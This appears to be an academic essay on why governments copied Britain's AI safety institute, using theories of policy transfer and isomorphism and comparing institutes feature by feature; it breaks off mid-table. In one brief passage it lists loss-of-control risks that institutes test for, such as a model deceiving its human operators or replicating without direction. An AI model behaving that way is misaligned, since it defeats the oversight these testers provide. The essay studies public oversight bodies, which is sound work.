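# Policy transfer and institutional isomorphism in the spread of AI safety institutes

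## The British institute and the governments that followed it

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and advises its government on them, usually without power to regulate. Britain announced the first one in October 2023. By December 2026, nine other national governments and the European Union had followed. Some founded a new organisation, while others gave an existing one the job, or little more than the name.

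Political scientists have two terms that fit what happened. Policy transfer means using knowledge about one place's policies or institutions in another. Institutional isomorphism means organisations in one field coming to resemble each other, whether or not the resemblance helps them do their work. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) described the institutes as perhaps the first model of AI governance that different governments have adopted in a similar form. They set aside the question of why the model emerged.

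### Frontier models and the case for public testers

The institutes mainly test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which are built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A general-purpose model can write software, answer chemistry questions and draft a letter, so nobody can list in advance everything it might do. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper, acknowledges that people dispute the meaning of "frontier". It also extends the institute's scope to narrow systems, built for a single task, where the potential for harm is high.

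An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers might, for instance, give a model a practice computer network and record how far it gets in breaking in. The government named four areas for early work:

- abilities that criminals or hostile states could use, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons;
- effects on society, including persuasion and bias;
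- the strength of the safeguards around a model;
- loss of control, meaning behaviour such as deceiving human operators or replicating without human direction.

These tests have no pass mark. The institute would not declare any system safe, and the government warned that evaluators can underestimate what a model can do.

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) argued that the state should do this itself rather than leave developers "marking their own homework". Developers, he said, were the only people testing the safety of their models, did not always understand what those models might become capable of, and were competing to build the best ones quickest. He also said that only governments can properly assess risks to national security, and that nobody can write sensible laws for a technology they do not yet understand. The founding paper adds that developers' safety research followed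 no common standard and that no outsider could verify the results.

This is a good argument for having public testers somewhere, but a weaker one for having them in every capital. A frontier model is much the same product in Ottawa as in London, and Sunak promised to make the institute's work available to the world, so a government that trusted British results could in principle have used them instead of paying for its own institute. The national-security point does apply to other countries, since states do not share all their secrets, and a country may also want tests in its own languages. But the British reasons do not by themselves explain why there were ten more adopters.

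### From taskforce to institute

The institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced on 24 April 2023. (A foundation model is a large model, trained on vast amounts of data, that can serve many purposes.) The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* emphasises growth. The taskforce would build "sovereign" national capability, spread the technology through the economy and keep Britain competitive, and its money would go on infrastructure and public procurement. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, promised to put safety and reliability first, though largely so that businesses and the public would trust the technology enough to adopt it. Ministers modelled the taskforce on the Covid-19 Vaccines Taskforce, and it reported directly to the prime minister and Donelan.

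Safety became central to the body's purpose in the months after the April announcement, as Britain prepared to host a summit on AI safety. Some accounts leave out this change. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* says the body kept the same purpose through several changes of name, to evaluate, discuss and mitigate AI risks, but the April announcement does not support this.

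The government appointed Ian Hogarth, a tech entrepreneur from outside the civil service, to chair the AI Foundation Model Taskforce (UK government, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). Ministers told Parliament that they had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. Sunak announced the institute on 26 October, and the government launched it on 2 November, the last day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

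The launch changed the status of an existing team. Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, described it to a House of Lords committee chair as a transition to a more permanent structure. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that ministers moved safety research and evaluations to the institute but kept the search for public-sector uses and the strengthening of national AI capability in the science and technology department. So other governments later copied only the part of the taskforce's work that went to the institute.

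The institute planned to test models before and after release, but it had no statutory powers and no legal right to see the models. Companies had pledged to give the taskforce priority access, but the UK government said only that it would seek the same for the institute. The institute was not a regulator and had no responsibility for decisions to release models. If a developer refused access or ignored a bad result, the institute had no legal remedy.

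The institute did have technical staff, computing power and money. Its first researchers came from the taskforce, and companies and civil society groups had offered to second more. It would get priority access to the new national AI computing resource. The government also promised to fund it at the taskforce's 2024–25 level every year for the rest of the decade, as long as it could show that it still needed the money.

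The British government also wanted prestige. Sunak told his audience that British leadership in safe AI would attract jobs and investment, and he described both the institute and the summit as the "world's first". The original institute therefore combined a practical purpose with a wish to lead, which matters when judging the governments that adopted the model later.

### The adopters

The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* includes statements from five foreign governments. The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, promised to work "in lockstep" through a US institute that Washington had announced the day before. Singapore agreed to develop testing tools jointly with Britain. Canada and Japan welcomed the new body. The German government was cooler, saying it was "interestedly taking notice". All five have since set up or designated an institute, though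 Germany took nearly three years.

| Government | Announced | Founded or started | New or relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 26 October 2023 | 2 November 2023 | Relabelled taskforce, made permanent |
| United States | 1 November 2023 | November 2023 | New, inside the federal standards agency |
| Japan | December 2023 | February 2024 | New, inside an existing agency |
| European Union (AI Office) | Design work from 2021 | Early 2024 | New, but a regulator |
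| Singapore | May 2024 | May 2024 | Relabelled research centre, founded in 2022 |
| Canada | April 2024 | November 2024 | New, inside a ministry |
| South Korea | May 2024 | November 2024 | New, inside a research institute |
| France | 31 January 2025 | 31 January 2025 | New name for joint work by existing bodies |
| India | 30 January 2025 | 2025, as a network of partner institutions | New label within an existing AI programme |
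| Australia | 25 November 2025 | Early 2026 (planned) | New, inside a ministry |
| Germany | 8 June 2026 | 31 August 2026 | New name over teams at two existing agencies |
| Kenya | No institute announced | None | Member of the international network only |

The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes the British institute as the model for those in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. The dates are consistent with this for most of them. The American case is less clear, because the American announcement came six days after Sunak's speech, which is too little time to design an agency. The White House was also issuing a large executive order on AI at the time, and the British and American plans probably developed in parallel. Araujo and colleagues count the American institute among those that the British process heavily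 influenced, but they include in that process the whole run-up to Bletchley, which had begun months earlier.

The EU AI Office fits the pattern least well. The EU had been designing a body to govern AI since 2021, two years before Britain's taskforce, and the office enforces the AI Act, which carries fines. It belongs in the table because it has a unit for AI safety, treats evaluations of general-purpose models as core work and represents the EU among the institutes. Its founding date depends on what counts as its launch. Araujo and colleagues put it in early 2024, while other accounts give May of that year.

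The British institute was itself a relabelled taskforce, but it had a working team. Whether a relabelled institute has substance depends on whether the older body could already test frontier models or acquired people who could. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues did not have enough information to tell whether Singapore's repurposed centre had become a similar body in practice.

The list depends on what counts as an institute. Araujo and colleagues left out the Chinese AI Safety Network, a group of Chinese organisations, because it appeared to have little government involvement and they could not tell whether its listed projects went beyond what its members would have done anyway. Other governments may have units that test models under a different name, which are easy to miss.

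### The British institute in late 2026

Britain's institute has outlasted two changes of prime minister, and in February 2025 "Security" replaced "Safety" in its name. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the institute's parent department, which covered science and technology. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, dated 22 July, assigns responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office. The government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, published two days later, more precisely names the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new body that also houses Burnham's AI taskforce. The move brought the institute closer to the prime minister, but neither announcement included new legal powers.

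The AI Security Institute is also growing. It says it has over 100 technical staff, and according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the government promised it an additional £120 million in October 2026. That month, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with leading developers and the US government. They were also considering stronger legal protections, including ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Three years after its launch, the institute had a bigger budget and a more central position but still no enforcement powers.

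### The work or the standing

Germany, the latest adopter, shows how hard it is to tell why a government set up an institute. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet KI-Sicherheitsinstitut* (2026) notes that the federal cybersecurity office had already been handling tasks of this kind, while numerous other states had dedicated institutes. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, trace the decision to a pledge Germany made at the 2024 Seoul summit and name the British institute as an inspiration. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, welcomed the decision because Germany was drawing level with Britain, the United States and France. These accounts suggest that Germany was acquiring what its peers already had.

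Other evidence suggests that Germany had a practical motive. Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* places the decision in the context of the arrival of Mythos, an Anthropic model able to find weaknesses in operating systems, to which the German government at first had no access. A state without such access has reason to want testers whom developers will trust with their models. According to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026), the institute opened in Berlin without a photo call or ceremony, which would be unusual if the government had wanted it for show.

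The governments in the table may have wanted the work that the British institute does, or the approval and standing that come with having one. A government, or even a single minister, can have both motives, but they lead to different institutes. A government that wants the work has reason to pay for engineers, computing power and access to models, and to keep paying after attention has moved on, whereas one that wants the standing gets most of it on the day it announces the institute.

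## How political science explains copying between governments

Ministers do not usually admit to founding an agency for appearances, so researchers have to infer why a government copied an institution from other evidence, such as when it acted, which model it cited and which features it kept. Three bodies of research help to interpret that evidence. Sociologists have studied the causes of institutional isomorphism. Scholars of policy transfer study who carried a policy or institution from one place to another, and how. Scholars of policy diffusion compare many governments to see whether one adoption makes the next more likely.

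### Isomorphism

The American sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell set out the best-known theory in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983). Organisations in a new field tend to differ widely but become alike as the field matures, and DiMaggio and Powell described three kinds of pressure that cause this.

Coercive isomorphism results from pressure on an organisation from other organisations it depends on and from the expectations of the society around it. The pressure may be legal, as when a factory fits pollution controls to comply with regulations, or less formal, as when a charity does what it thinks its funders expect. A government that set up an AI safety institute because an ally had made this a condition of cooperation would be an example.

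Mimetic isomorphism is imitation under uncertainty. When the people running an organisation do not understand its technology well, or cannot agree what it is for, they can avoid a long search by modelling it on another organisation that looks successful. DiMaggio and Powell give the example of Japan in the late nineteenth century, whose government sent officials to study the courts, army and police in France and the navy and postal system in Britain.

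Normative isomorphism comes from the professions. People who trained in the same subjects, attend the same conferences and move between the same employers tend to agree on how to do a job properly. An institute that hired from the same few laboratories and universities as its British counterpart would probably run similar tests, even if nobody in its government had asked it to copy Britain.

DiMaggio and Powell turned these ideas into hypotheses. They predicted that the more an organisation depends on another, the more it will come to resemble it. The less certain people are about which means produce which ends, or the more ambiguous their goals, the more they should model their organisation on one they believe to be successful. Hiring by academic credentials and taking part in professional associations should also make organisations more alike. Organisations in a field should converge faster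 when they have few visible models to choose from.

AI testing met several of these conditions in 2024. Nobody could say how much harm testing before release prevents, "safety" covered everything from biased answers to biological weapons, and a government looking for an example to follow had only two or three to choose from. If the theory is right, imitation should have been common. But these conditions do not prove that any particular government imitated, and they would also have made it difficult for a government honestly looking for evidence to find it.

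### Policy transfer

Dolowitz and Marsh (2000), in *Learning from abroad*, count borrowing from the past, as well as from abroad, as policy transfer. By this definition, the British institute is partly a product of transfer, because ministers modelled its predecessor on the Covid-19 Vaccines Taskforce.

Dolowitz and Marsh's framework, which they began developing in a 1996 article, is a list of questions to ask about any case of policy transfer. The first two are who took part and what they transferred. Participants can include elected politicians, civil servants, parties, pressure groups, outside experts and international organisations. They might transfer a policy's goals, its content, the tools for carrying it out, an institution or just an idea. A government can also draw a negative lesson and avoid what another has done. The remaining questions are where the lesson came from, how much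 of it survived, what got in the way, and whether the transfer contributed to the policy's success or failure.

In this framework, transfers also range from voluntary to coerced. At one end, policymakers freely look for lessons and weigh them rationally, and at the other, a foreign power imposes a policy directly. In between, a treaty may oblige a government to act, or the government may feel it has to act even though nobody compels it, for example because it wants international acceptance. Many decisions to found AI safety institutes could belong in this middle range. Germany, for instance, had made a pledge at the Seoul summit in 2024, but no other country could have forced it to open an institute in 2026.

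Transfer also comes in degrees:

- copying, where a government adopts a programme more or less whole;
- emulation, where it keeps the idea behind the programme and works out its own details;
- combination, where it mixes elements from several places;
- inspiration, where a foreign example prompts a change but the result owes little to the original.

An institute that used Britain's list of risks but sat inside a standards agency, as the American one does, would be a combination. The degree of transfer is useful to establish, since taking only an institute's name is very different from taking its testing methods, but it does not explain why a government copied. A government might copy an institute closely because it had studied the results and liked them, or because close copying was quick.

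"Emulation" has two meanings in this research. In work on policy transfer, it refers to a fairly thoughtful degree of borrowing. Most researchers on diffusion use it for a motive, where a government adopts a policy because of who else has it, whatever the policy achieves. So a claim that Canada's institute emulates Britain's could mean that Canadian officials carefully adapted the idea or that they wanted Canada to be grouped with countries like Britain. "Imitation" is a clearer word for the motive.

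### Four mechanisms of diffusion

In *Introduction*, which opens a journal symposium on the spread of free markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) write that international policy diffusion occurs when earlier choices in other countries systematically affect a government's decisions. *Transnational diffusion*, a later handbook chapter, reports a consensus that diffusion results from this kind of interdependence. A map of countries with the same policy or a rising curve of adoptions is therefore not enough to establish diffusion. Simmons and colleagues distinguish four mechanisms of diffusion and propose a test for each.

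Coercion occurs when a powerful country, or an international organisation under its influence, changes a weaker country's incentives through threats, money or control over information and expertise. To show that coercion explains an adoption, a researcher has to identify who applied the pressure, show that they favoured the policy, and find the channel they used. The countries most dependent on the powerful actor should also be the most likely to adopt the policy. In softer versions, a large country sets a standard that others would be worse off ignoring, or frames the debate so that its own approach seems the obvious choice.

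Competition can lead governments to copy their rivals. If one country cuts a tax and attracts investment, its competitors have reason to follow even if they preferred the old rate. This mechanism works only if the policy affects trade or investment fairly soon and governments know who their competitors are. Simmons and colleagues criticise studies that only measure how open a country is to world markets. A proper test would check whether a government responds more to its own rivals, such as countries that sell similar goods, than to other countries.

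Learning is a change in beliefs in response to evidence. In economists' model, a person starts with an estimate of how likely a claim is and revises it by Bayes' rule. Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that a public institute would find serious flaws that developers miss, so the odds are 3 to 7. They then see a test result from abroad that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 12 to 7, and their estimate rises to about 63%. Measurable success in one country should therefore make adoption in others more likely.

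Policymakers can learn the wrong lesson because they have limited time and may look only at famous cases or familiar countries. They can also mistake each other's decisions for evidence. If ten governments set up institutes, an eleventh may conclude that institutes work. But if nine of the ten were following the first, their decisions add almost nothing to what the first government knew. Simmons and colleagues cite economic models of this herd behaviour, in which people ignore their own information and follow a few leaders, with poor results for everyone.

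Imitation, which Simmons and colleagues call emulation, depends on what governments regard as appropriate. Policymakers often cannot tell which policy works better, so they rely on theories, on experts who advocate a solution, or on the example of countries they regard as peers. Researchers can test for imitation by allowing for the other mechanisms and then looking at membership of professional and international bodies that promote the policy, and at ties of language, religion or history. Imitation in this sense is broader than copying a prestigious leader and includes much of what DiMaggio and Powell called normative isomorphism.

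The symposium's studies found different results for different policies. Developing countries were much more likely to sign treaties protecting foreign investors when their main economic competitors had signed them, and the researchers found no sign that shared language, region or colonial history mattered. A study by Chang Kil Lee and David Strang of cuts to public employment in rich countries is harder to classify. Governments responded to evidence that a smaller public sector helped the economy, and heavily discounted evidence that a larger one did. They were learning, but economists had already persuaded them what the evidence would show. Governments may treat evidence about AI safety institutes the same way, especially when the people assessing an institute's results also recommended creating it.

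### Anti-smoking laws in American cities

Shipan and Volden (2008) tested all four mechanisms on one set of data in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*. They distinguish learning, in which policymakers focus on a policy and its consequences, from imitation, in which they focus on the government that adopted it and try to look like that government. A child who avoids a hot stove after seeing someone else get burned is learning, while one who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did is imitating.

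The study followed the 675 largest cities in the United States, all with at least 50,000 people, from 1975 to 2000. It recorded when each city first restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to tobacco. For each kind of law, the data included one observation per city per year until the city passed one. This let Shipan and Volden estimate how likely a city was to act in a given year if it had not already done so. Only about 1.5% of the observations were adoptions. They also controlled for differences between cities and states, including income, education, smoking rates and the number of tobacco lobbyists, to avoid mistaking similar choices by similar cities for copying.

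| Mechanism | What Shipan and Volden measured | Effect on the odds of adoption, tested alone | With all four mechanisms in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population already under other cities' laws | 49% higher for each extra 10 percentage points | Coefficient about a fifth smaller |
| Competition | Population of nearby cities without the law, relative to the city's own | 33% lower for a typical (one standard deviation) increase | Coefficient about a quarter smaller |
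| Imitation | Whether the nearest larger city had the law | About three times as high | Coefficient less than half as large |
| Coercion | Whether the state had its own law, or had barred local ones | 26% lower with a state law, 94% lower with a bar | Little change |

The estimate for imitation changed most when the other mechanisms were added to the model. A city's odds of adopting a law were then about 1.6 times as high if the nearest larger city had one, down from three times. Much of what had looked like imitation was learning from other cities, including that larger neighbour. Most earlier studies had tested one mechanism at a time, and this result suggests that some of them identified the wrong one.

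Shipan and Volden also tested timing. They expected imitation to happen quickly or not at all, because a city that wants to look like its neighbour has no reason to wait for results. When they reran the model using conditions from two years earlier, the coefficient for imitation fell by nearly half, while those for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter.

City size also mattered. For a city of 50,000 people, a law in the nearest larger city raised the odds of adoption by 59%. For a city of 500,000 the increase was 34%, and it disappeared at about 1.2 million. Learning had a stronger effect in larger cities. Each extra percentage point of the state's population under a similar law raised the odds by 3.2% in the smaller city and 4.7% in the larger one. Shipan and Volden attribute this to larger cities having bigger and more professional governments, which can make better use of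 evidence. If countries behave similarly, governments with few AI specialists should be more inclined to copy an institute without examining what it has achieved.

Shipan and Volden's findings are good evidence that the mechanisms exist and that researchers can sometimes tell them apart, but their method is harder to apply to AI safety institutes. Their measure of learning captures only the opportunity to learn, based on how many people already lived under such laws. They defend it on the grounds that cities seldom repealed these laws and public health research found that they worked, and they acknowledge that it would suit a policy without such evidence less well. If nobody has shown that institutes reduce harm, a count of existing institutes could measure imitation as easily as learning.

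Coercion also means different things in the two cases. State governments mostly stopped cities from passing their own laws, whereas a powerful country that coerced others over AI testing might well push them to adopt it. The smoking data contain roughly 500 adoptions, but only about ten institutes followed Britain's, which is too few for a model of this kind.

### What each explanation predicts for an institute

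Governments can adopt the same policy without copying each other, just as people on a street open their umbrellas at the same moment because it has started to rain. Governments everywhere watched the same AI models arrive on the market, and several may have decided separately that they needed public servants who could test them. Simmons and colleagues treat independent decisions of this kind as the null hypothesis. To reject it, a researcher has to show that domestic conditions alone cannot explain when governments acted.

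Independence can also be partial. A government might decide for its own reasons to test AI models, then look abroad for a way to organise the work. The decision to have an institute and the choice of its form are separate and may have different explanations.

The theorists were not writing about AI, but their arguments imply different accounts of how a new institute came about. The table lists shared professional norms as a separate explanation because an institute shaped by its researchers should look different from one that ministers set up to match a prestigious peer.

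| Explanation | When governments found institutes | Models they cite | Features they copy | Who pushes | If the leader changes course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | After earlier institutes have produced results | Those with the best results, whatever their standing | Whatever has worked, with changes to suit local needs | Officials and specialists who have studied the results | They follow if the evidence supports the change |
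| Imitation | Soon after a leading country acts, before results exist | Prestigious countries and close peers | Visible features, such as the name and mission | Political leaders and diplomats | They follow quickly, with little discussion of evidence |
| Competition | Soon after a rival gains an advantage, or seems about to | Rivals for investment, talent or access to developers | Whatever gives the rival its advantage | Industry and economic ministries | They follow if they would otherwise lose out |
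| Coercion | After a demand, condition or threat | The model that the stronger party prefers | What the stronger party can check | A foreign government or international body | They follow for as long as they depend on the leader |
| Shared professional norms | Once enough specialists have entered government | Whatever the profession regards as good practice | Testing methods, job roles and research priorities | Researchers and expert networks | Methods stay the same even if names change |
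| Independent decisions | When the problem becomes pressing at home | Possibly none, or existing domestic agencies | Little, except by coincidence | Domestic agencies and politicians | Nothing changes |

No single column is decisive. An institute founded within months of Britain's could result from imitation, competition or an independent response to the same models. Citations are weak evidence too, because officials can mention Britain out of courtesy or to justify a decision they had already made. The pattern across several columns is more informative. If a government acted before there were results, cited only prestigious countries and copied the name but not the testing staff, imitation explains its decision better than learning does.

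The last column may be the most useful, because explanations that fit an institute's founding equally well can imply different responses when the leader later changes policy. A government that wanted an institute for domestic reasons can ignore the change, while one that wanted to match the leader has to decide whether to follow. New evidence or pressure from a shared ally may arrive at the same time as the leader's change, which would make it hard to tell what caused a government's response.

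A government may want an institute for the work it does or for the standing it confers, and only some of the mechanisms imply one motive over the other. Learning implies that the government wanted the work, while imitation implies that it wanted the standing. Competition could involve either. If developers share unreleased models only with competent testers, a government competing for access has to build a competent institute, but one that wants to reassure investors may need only a good launch. A government under coercion has reason to do only what the stronger party can verify.

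### Objections to the theories

The categories overlap, as their creators admit. Simmons and colleagues give the example of the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble. The Fund is coercive when it makes free-market policies a condition of a loan, but governments may also adopt its ideas because they find them authoritative. Learning is hard to tell from imitation when policymakers look only at countries they consider similar. Even DiMaggio and Powell's Japanese example is ambiguous, since the officials who supposedly imitated Europe had gone there to study.

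Shipan and Volden reply that overlapping mechanisms can still produce different patterns. A city can learn from a distant city of any size, whereas it competes with nearby cities and imitates larger ones. This is a fair answer with 675 cities to compare, but it is less reassuring for AI institutes. Britain is the most prestigious model, the earliest source of results and the host of the summit where many governments met, so its followers would have looked to it under almost any of these explanations.

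Motives are hard to observe even in a single case. Aydin, in *Understanding how policymakers respond to problems by learning from abroad*, notes that it is often difficult to tell whether policymakers had a foreign model imposed on them, imitated it without much reflection or learned from it. Officials also have a reason to say they studied the evidence rather than followed other governments, because it sounds better. Motives can also differ within a government. A science ministry may want engineers while a prime minister wants an announcement, and both can support the same proposal.

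Researchers can rely less on governments' statements and more on their costly choices, such as hiring specialists or continuing to pay them after a change of government. Internal papers would also help where available. This evidence can show which explanation a government acted as if it believed, though not what anyone actually thought. It is more useful for explaining why an institute survived than why a minister first proposed it.

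The theory of isomorphism faces a more basic complaint. *Speaking for Human Being* (2024), an essay sympathetic to neo-institutionalism, the school associated with DiMaggio and Powell, discusses the charges that the school is tautological, treats everything as institutional and leaves out politics and power. The charge of tautology is serious because if a researcher infers social pressure from the resemblance between two institutes, then uses that pressure to explain the resemblance, no evidence could count against the theory. Researchers can avoid this by finding separate evidence of the pressure, such as a dated pledge or a condition attached to cooperation, and by saying beforehand what would count as its absence.

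The complaint about power is only partly fair, because coercive isomorphism is about dependence. But a researcher who looks only at why followers copied can miss what the leader gained. Britain has an interest in other countries adopting its testing methods, and its government wanted to be seen as the leader. A full explanation therefore has to cover what Britain did as well as what the countries copying it wanted.

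According to *Policy transfer in critical perspective*, much research on policy transfer concentrates on voluntary transfer between developed countries and assumes that rational political actors examine foreign policies for possible use at home. The framework does allow for coercion, so the problem lies more in the cases researchers choose than in the theory. The focus on developed countries matters less for AI safety institutes, because most of the governments that have them are rich. The assumption of rational scrutiny is a bigger problem, because it would lead researchers to treat every government that adopted an institute as having learned from others, without checking whether it had.

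All three bodies of research can also mislead when researchers study only the governments that created an AI safety institute. Most governments have not, though many of them face the same models and the same uncertainty, and share some of the same professional networks. An explanation that fits these governments as well as it fits the adopters says little about why only some governments adopted. Kenya is a useful comparison because it joined the international network without announcing an institute, which may have brought it some of the standing of having one at a much lower cost.

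## Which parts of the British model were kept and which were changed

An institute in Tokyo or Berlin can resemble the British one in some respects and differ in others, so it helps to compare them feature by feature. Seven features of the British model are specific enough to check:

- a dedicated body with its own name, head and staff;
- a focus on frontier models;
- testing by the institute's own staff;
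- no regulatory powers;
- special arrangements for hiring and pay;
- direct access to ministers;
- agreements with developers on access to their models.

The British founding paper covers most of this list, but Britain worked out the hiring arrangements later. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the institute approached the commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, in 2024. The institute was competing for specialists who expected to start work about a week after applying. The commission can make exceptions to the rule of fair and open competition, and it let the institute recruit a small number of people under "class approvals", which set conditions on the type of role and the interviews. The commission later extended the method to other organisations. The institute still pays less than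 the private sector, however, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

The taskforce's direct access to ministers has continued under Burnham. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be security adviser to the prime minister's AI taskforce. In November 2026 the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Burnham directly in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

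The institute has no basis in legislation, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out, and its mandate shifted twice in its first 15 months. The lack of legislation makes the institute easy for a new government to redirect. It also made the model easy to adopt, because another government could set up a similar institute without passing a law.

### Japan, feature by feature

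A feature counts as present if a source describes it, and as partly present if the institute has a weaker or broader version of it. If an official overview does not mention a feature, the entry is "unclear", because the omission alone is not evidence that the institute lacks it.

Japan is coded "yes" for having a dedicated body. An overview by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) describes an organisation with its own name, an executive director and six teams, inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency. The director, Akiko Murakami, was also group chief data officer at the insurer Sompo, and many of the staff were on secondment from government and private companies, so a stricter coder might put "partly".

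Japan's institute partly kept the British focus on frontier models. It sets its scope flexibly, with working groups on healthcare, robotics and data quality, and gives priority to work that supports the government's AI guidelines for business. However, *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the Centre for Future Generations, lists Japan among the governments that had committed to evaluating advanced models.

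The institute only partly kept the British practice of doing its own testing. Most of what it published in its first full year was guidance, including guides to AI evaluation and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). One team develops methods and environments for evaluation, but Araujo and colleagues reported that the institute had ruled out doing its own research and development and planned to use evaluations from its foreign partners.

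*No regulatory powers: yes.* The Centre for Future Generations found only one body with such powers in its comparison, the EU AI Office.

*Special hiring or pay was partly kept.* Secondments bring in people from companies, as Britain also hoped to do, but the overview mentions no special pay or recruitment rules.

The institute partly kept the British model's direct access to ministers. It reports its plans and results to a council that the Cabinet Office leads, with officials from 12 ministries and agencies. This gives it wide reach across government, but not the direct access to the prime minister that Hogarth had.

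*Developer agreements: unclear.* The overview lists none.

Japan therefore kept the organisation and its advisory role but changed much of the work, perhaps partly because Britain was not its only model. The overview traces the institute to both the Bletchley summit and the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan began as chair of the G7 in 2023. The institute also translated an American framework for managing AI risks and published two documents matching it to Japan's guidelines.

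### How the host changed the institute

The United States put its institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, titled with the institute's current name, describes it as industry's main point of contact within the government. Its staff help write guidelines and voluntary standards and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to testing before release. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* adds that Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements.

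NIST's influence on the American institute was visible early. One of the institute's first substantial publications, in July 2024, was draft guidance on managing the risk of misuse, which Araujo and colleagues compare to standards work, whereas the British institute had published results from its own evaluations two months earlier. NIST was also planning model evaluations in a separate programme, so the American institute had a potential rival inside its own agency.

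The American institute was also further from political leaders, at least at first, because it was a unit of NIST, an agency within the Department of Commerce. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reports that the head of NIST became acting director when the institute's director resigned in July 2026 after three months in office. By November, according to Euronews' *US-AI-Sicherheitszentrum CAISSI* (2026), the centre had no head but had closer ties to the White House. Those ties bring it nearer to the British arrangement, though nothing suggests that Washington was following Britain.

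Singapore gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which already worked on testing, safer model design and ways to show where AI-generated content came from. Using a university centre let Singapore start quickly, but the centre already had its own agenda. The Centre for Future Generations credited Singapore with red-teaming a frontier model by 2024, when several newer institutes were still recruiting. It also noted that the Digital Trust Centre had to balance safety against innovation and AI adoption.

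France already had specialists in several state bodies. In July 2024 its national computer science institute and its national testing laboratory launched a joint AI evaluation centre. According to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026), the institute that followed in 2025 joins four existing organisations with expertise in cybersecurity, digital research, technical testing and regulation, but is not a separate legal entity. It presumably has only the powers its members already have.

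Germany began in a similar way. Pralle and colleagues describe a "virtual institution" based mainly at the Federal Office for Information Security, which covers security, and the Federal Network Agency, which covers safety. Both hosts are regulators, which is awkward because the institute is not supposed to be one. German interest groups have argued for a clear separation so that developers will trust the institute. A virtual body can start work before anyone has settled its legal form, but it may struggle to prove this separation to a company deciding whether to share an unreleased model.

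The remaining four governments opened their institutes after the comparisons of 2024, which therefore say little or nothing about how they work:

- South Korea put its institute inside a research institute, which should make it easier to find scientists.
- Canada chose a ministry that works with a research charity. The ministry is close to policy, while the charity offers a link to researchers whom the government does not employ. Araujo and colleagues listed evaluations as Canada's planned activity but thought it unlikely to work at the frontier except through Britain and the United States.
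- Australia also chose a government department, with similar advantages for policy and the same need to find technical staff.
- India set up a hub with academic spokes. This can draw on many specialists without hiring them, though a developer might hesitate to share an unreleased model with several universities.

Judging by these hosts, South Korea, Canada and Australia have a dedicated body and India partly has one. Their other features are mostly unclear.

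Wählisch lists Kenya among the places with an institute, although Kenya has only joined the network. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes building on Kenya's involvement to create an institute for the whole continent, which would test models developed in Africa. The proposal would keep the British idea of a public body that tests models, but it would test local models instead of frontier ones.

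### The European exception

In *AI Safety Institutes*, Variengien and Martinet (2024) expected the EU AI Office's safety unit to do work similar to that of the national institutes, although the office's main job was regulation. The Centre for Future Generations argued that the office was not an AI safety institute. The European Commission had designed it around the AI Act and gave it the duties of an institute only when the network formed.

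Part of the centre's evidence was the office's slow hiring. More than 100 days after its launch, the office had no head for its safety unit and no chief scientist, while the American institute had found a head of AI safety in 74 days. These figures cover only each body's first months, and slow hiring does not prove that a regulator cannot test models.

A regulator can compel companies to cooperate, but they may be less open with an organisation that might later penalise them. An institute without regulatory powers avoids this problem but depends on developers' goodwill. Wählisch points out that an institute that criticises a developer too forcefully may lose access to that developer's models. The prospect of greater openness could still give a government a practical reason to leave out regulatory powers, apart from Britain's example.

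### From copying to inspiration

The table summarizes the evidence on the six best-documented bodies. "Yes" means a body shares the British feature, so "yes" for "no regulatory powers" means it has none. The entries record what each body does or is supposed to do, not how well it does it.

| | United States | Japan | Singapore | France | Germany | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated body | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
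| Frontier focus | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
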